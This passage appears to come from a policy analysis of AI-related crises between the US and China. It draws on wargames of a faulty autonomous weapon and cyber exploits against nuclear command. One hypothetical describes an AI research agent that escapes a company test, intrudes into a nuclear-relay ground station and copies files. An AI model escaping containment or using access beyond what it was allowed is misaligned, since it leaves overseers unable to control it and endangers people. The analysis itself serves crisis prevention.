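| 12 hours | Chinese engineers say that the software took the destroyer for a towed target from an exercise the day before | American engineers compare this with the destroyer's own records |
| 24 hours | The records fit the explanation, though they do not prove it | The president demands compensation, a withdrawal of similar vessels and an inquiry |

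This arrangement could fail as early as the first minute, before anyone in either capital knows about the incident. The destroyer's captain may suspect that the coast guard ship is controlling the vessel. If the captain sinks that ship too, China will have its own dead and an angry public, and Washington's hold will come too late. The rules of engagement must therefore set in advance how much evidence a captain needs before firing on a crewed ship nearby.

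#### What players did

The closest published exercise is the Taiwan Strait game that Lamparth and colleagues used to compare language models with experts and later expanded to 214 experts in 48 teams. In that game, a faulty American AI weapon harms Chinese militia members.

The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time and others 95–99%. They also varied how well the crew was trained. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, but China's behaviour after the deaths did. In one version, Beijing condemned the shooting but called for calm, and its boats withdrew. In the other, it claimed the waters around Taiwan and moved to control flights to the island.

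The result suggests that what a government does after an incident matters more to its rival than how well its software performed in tests. The evidence is indirect, because teams learned the accuracy figures while setting rules for the weapon but learned of China's behaviour only after the weapon had failed, and because the players represented the side that had fired. Still, the result supports asking China to stop its other vessels at minute 15 and leaving the explanation until later.

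In the same study, about 65% of the teams that began with de-escalatory choices chose aggressive ones after the deaths, compared with 94% of those that had begun aggressively. This result is less alarming than it looks because the researchers classed gathering intelligence and preserving the status quo as aggressive, so a cautious team could easily be counted as aggressive.

Keating played a version in which a Chinese system kills Americans. His team, made up of congressional staff and China specialists, advised Xi on a system with 95% accuracy in tests. Every group required a person to give the final order to fire, but the script had the system fire on an American ship anyway.

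That twist exposes a problem with Colin Kahl's proposal, in the exchange with Sisson, that both countries pledge to require human authorisation for any use of weapons in routine encounters. The pledge should make accidents rarer, but if one happened anyway, the victim would have more reason to think that someone had authorised the shots. The pledge would work better if each side also recorded every authorisation in a form it could show the other.

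According to DefenseScoop (2024), American and Chinese experts at an unofficial meeting role-played a case in which a mistake by one country's algorithm killed a pilot from the other, with the countries renamed Green-Land and Blue-Land. They quickly recognised that, in a tense relationship, neither side would believe the death was an accident. Extensive work on safety standards and transparency beforehand might help. In this section's invented incident, the Americans can check for themselves that the vessels have stopped, so their restraint does not depend on believing China's account.

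#### Using the 24 hours

The hold should cover more than missile strikes. In Keating's game, the United States responded to the deaths by starting joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Trump was close to declaring a formal alliance with the island. Either step could turn an accident into a dispute over Taiwan's status. In the simulations behind the Quincy Institute's manual, Chinese participants proposed three principles for handling a crisis, one of which was that neither side change the situation on the ground over the long term. Washington could accept that principle for 24 hours without endorsing China's claims.

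A committee can hold off on strikes and still send firm signals. Jaffer and Jones report that the human committee that made China back down in the George Mason game had decided not to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu. But it also told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. This is only one game, so it is weak evidence that the combination works.

Officials should be careful about how they announce the pause. If the president says publicly that it will end at noon tomorrow, Beijing may hear an ultimatum, and the Quincy Institute advises against ultimatums in its guidelines. It also warns that pressing for an early call between presidents may push Xi into a rigid, accusatory position before his government has worked out what happened. Military officers should therefore make contact first.

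The wreck is likely to cause a separate dispute. Chinese players in the institute's simulations allowed foreigners to search for missing people in areas China claims, but not to recover aircraft or vessels. Washington should request the search separately from the recovery of the wreck, so that a dispute over evidence does not delay a rescue. It could also send a coast guard ship to help search if one is close enough, because Chinese leaders regard coast guard ships as less provocative than warships.

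For the inquiry, Jiang suggests procedures modelled on international investigations of air accidents. The country where the accident happened normally leads these, and the aircraft's operator and manufacturer can take part. The aim is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. In the Taiwan Strait, however, the two governments could disagree about where the incident legally happened, so they would need to agree beforehand to lead such inquiries jointly.

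The two militaries already have a forum where they could settle these procedures. Dang's *US and China hold ‘candid’ maritime military safety talks in Hawaii* reports that they discussed how to avoid miscalculation when their forces encounter each other. IAPS models its proposed AI dialogue on the agreement behind such talks, because regular meetings and a narrow scope have helped similar dialogues survive.

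The United States can adopt some safety rules without waiting for China to agree. CNAS (2024) ran a tabletop exercise to test confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems in a hypothetical crisis. According to Breaking Defense, the resulting report argued that the United States should lead in setting rules for these systems, and the participants saw a case for safety protocols even if China did not agree to them. For instance, an American rule to keep crewed ships out of the gun range of uncrewed ones would have protected the three sailors whatever China did.

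#### If China does not answer

Now suppose that nobody acknowledges the message. Silence alone is weak evidence, given the record of unanswered calls, and the other vessels can tell Washington more. Assume a 20% chance that the attack was deliberate, and these illustrative figures:

| | If deliberate | If accidental |
|---|---|---|
| China stays silent | 80% | 60% |
| The other vessels stop within two hours | 20% | 80% |

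If China is silent but the vessels stop, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to about 8%:

*(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.08*

If China is silent and the vessels keep coming, the chance rises to about 57%. The calculation assumes that China's silence and the vessels' movements are unrelated once the cause is known. That may not be true if an order to stay silent also delays the order to stop the vessels.

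In the first case, Washington can keep the hold for the full 24 hours. In the second, it should move its ships away or disable the approaching vessels, which have no one on board. Either response protects the crews and gives the president an action to announce, while still ruling out strikes on crewed ships and Chinese territory. The second case is also harder politically at home, because the president would be defending restraint without any Chinese statement to cite.

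### An AI agent in a nuclear command network

American technicians find an unknown program at a satellite ground station that relays nuclear orders as well as ordinary military messages. The program has mapped the network and copied files, but does not seem to have changed anything.

| Time | What people know | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The program is active, and its purpose is unclear | Technicians copy it and its traffic, then disconnect the station |
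| Hour 3 | Test messages reach missile crews and bomber bases by other routes | Leaders keep launch authority where it is |
| Day 1 | The program is an AI agent that used servers in three countries | The full committee meets, and Washington questions Beijing, Moscow and the large AI companies |
| Day 3 | Beijing says that, as far as it knows, no Chinese agency was involved | Both sides' engineers begin to exchange network addresses |
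| Day 6 | A Chinese company supplies a log in which its research agent escapes from a test | Engineers compare the log with American records |
| Day 10 | The records match, and the company has shut the agent down | The committee recommends a joint review and no retaliation |

The disconnection is the first step that could go wrong. If technicians treat the program as an ordinary intrusion, they may delete it to restore service, and the committee will have little to examine the next day. Standing instructions should require them to preserve a copy first, unless this would delay nuclear communications.

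Leaders have ten days only because the other routes work. If the test messages failed, the committee would have to restore contact within hours and could not wait for engineers to trace the agent. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex networks that mix functions raise the risk of inadvertent or accidental use. The ground station in this example carries the second risk, because an agent that entered it to read ordinary military messages would also have reached the nuclear ones.

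#### What 115 teams did

The decision at hour 3 to leave launch authority alone is based on the largest relevant exercise. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a game with 580 players in 115 teams, each leading a nuclear state in a dispute with an equal rival. Some teams, chosen at random, had a cyber exploit that could probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons. Others were told that the rival had such an exploit against them, and the rest had both conditions or neither. In a second scenario, the rival invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

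No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. The differences between the groups were more surprising.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Players with a vulnerability mostly said it made them more cautious, because they doubted their weapons would work. Many scholars had expected a state that feared losing control of its weapons to use them early. All nine teams that used nuclear weapons held an exploit. If about half of the 97 teams in the second scenario had one, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

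Teams with an exploit were also keen to use it. Among those with no vulnerability of their own, 45% attacked the rival's command network in the first scenario and 82% in the second. In the invented incident, a deliberate intruder might therefore be more likely to act rashly than the victim.

Some teams responded dangerously to their vulnerability by giving lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons or planning to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful attack on the command network. If American leaders gave that order at hour 3, a research agent that escaped from a test could set off a nuclear war. The committee should therefore repair the communications and leave launch authority with the president and lawful successors.

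The game is a limited guide to a real crisis. Teams had about three hours for both scenarios and faced no live opponent, and Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one was likely to be. About 71% of the players were American. The vulnerable teams also held back partly because they believed a launch might fail, and leaders who trusted their backup routes would not have that reason for caution.

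#### What the committee can learn in ten days

An intrusion alone may not reveal its purpose, so each side's fears will affect how it interprets one. According to Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021), Chinese analysts worry that the United States could use cyber operations to help destroy China's nuclear forces before China could use them, and Americans worry that China could disable the forces that give the United States its advantage.

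According to the Quincy Institute's simulations, Chinese leaders may not realise how threatening it looks to gather intelligence or place cyber tools in American networks during a crisis. The official who argues for error should therefore test three explanations: an accident, a spying operation whose planners misjudged the reaction, and preparation for an attack. The agent's behaviour offers some evidence. An accident is more plausible if it collected files indiscriminately, while a hidden command to block launch orders would point to preparation for an attack.

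A government is unlikely to admit to spying through an official incident channel. The Quincy Institute proposes a "non-conversation" channel, in which one or two trusted people on each side, ideally former officials, would talk informally. If Beijing had ordered the intrusion, a trusted person on its side might say that it was only for intelligence and had stopped. Washington could not simply believe this, but its technicians could check whether the activity had ended.

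#### If the log is forged

The company supplied its log on day 6, and the match with American records persuaded the committee by day 10. Suppose instead that the log is false. How the Americans could discover this depends on who forged it.

An outsider might have forged the log to blame a Chinese company for someone else's agent. American engineers can test for this by keeping some of their records secret. If they recorded 50 connections to the ground station and disclosed only 40, a genuine log should contain the other ten, and a forger who knew only the disclosed ones would leave them out. The test works only if the engineers set those records aside before they begin the exchange on day 3.

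The agent's real owner might instead have taken a genuine log and deleted the order to enter the network. The edited log would still contain all 50 connections, so it would pass the test. To detect the deletion, the Americans would need a record the owner could not change, such as a hash lodged before the incident or data from another company whose servers the agent used.

Suppose such data reach Washington on day 8 and show a missing command. The committee would know that somebody hid something, but not whether the Chinese government ordered the intrusion. A company might delete a command to conceal an employee's misconduct or its own negligence. The next message to Beijing should therefore describe the discrepancy and ask for the original records, without accusing the government of an attack.

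If nobody discovers the forgery, the committee may close the case while the intruder still has hidden access. Schneider treats cyberattacks that exploit trust as a distinct danger, and forging a log exploits the trust that exchanging evidence is meant to build. The committee should have technicians rebuild the station and keep the backup routes in use even if the log looks genuine. The United States can then consider the log when deciding whether to retaliate or demand compensation, without relying on it for the safety of its nuclear communications.
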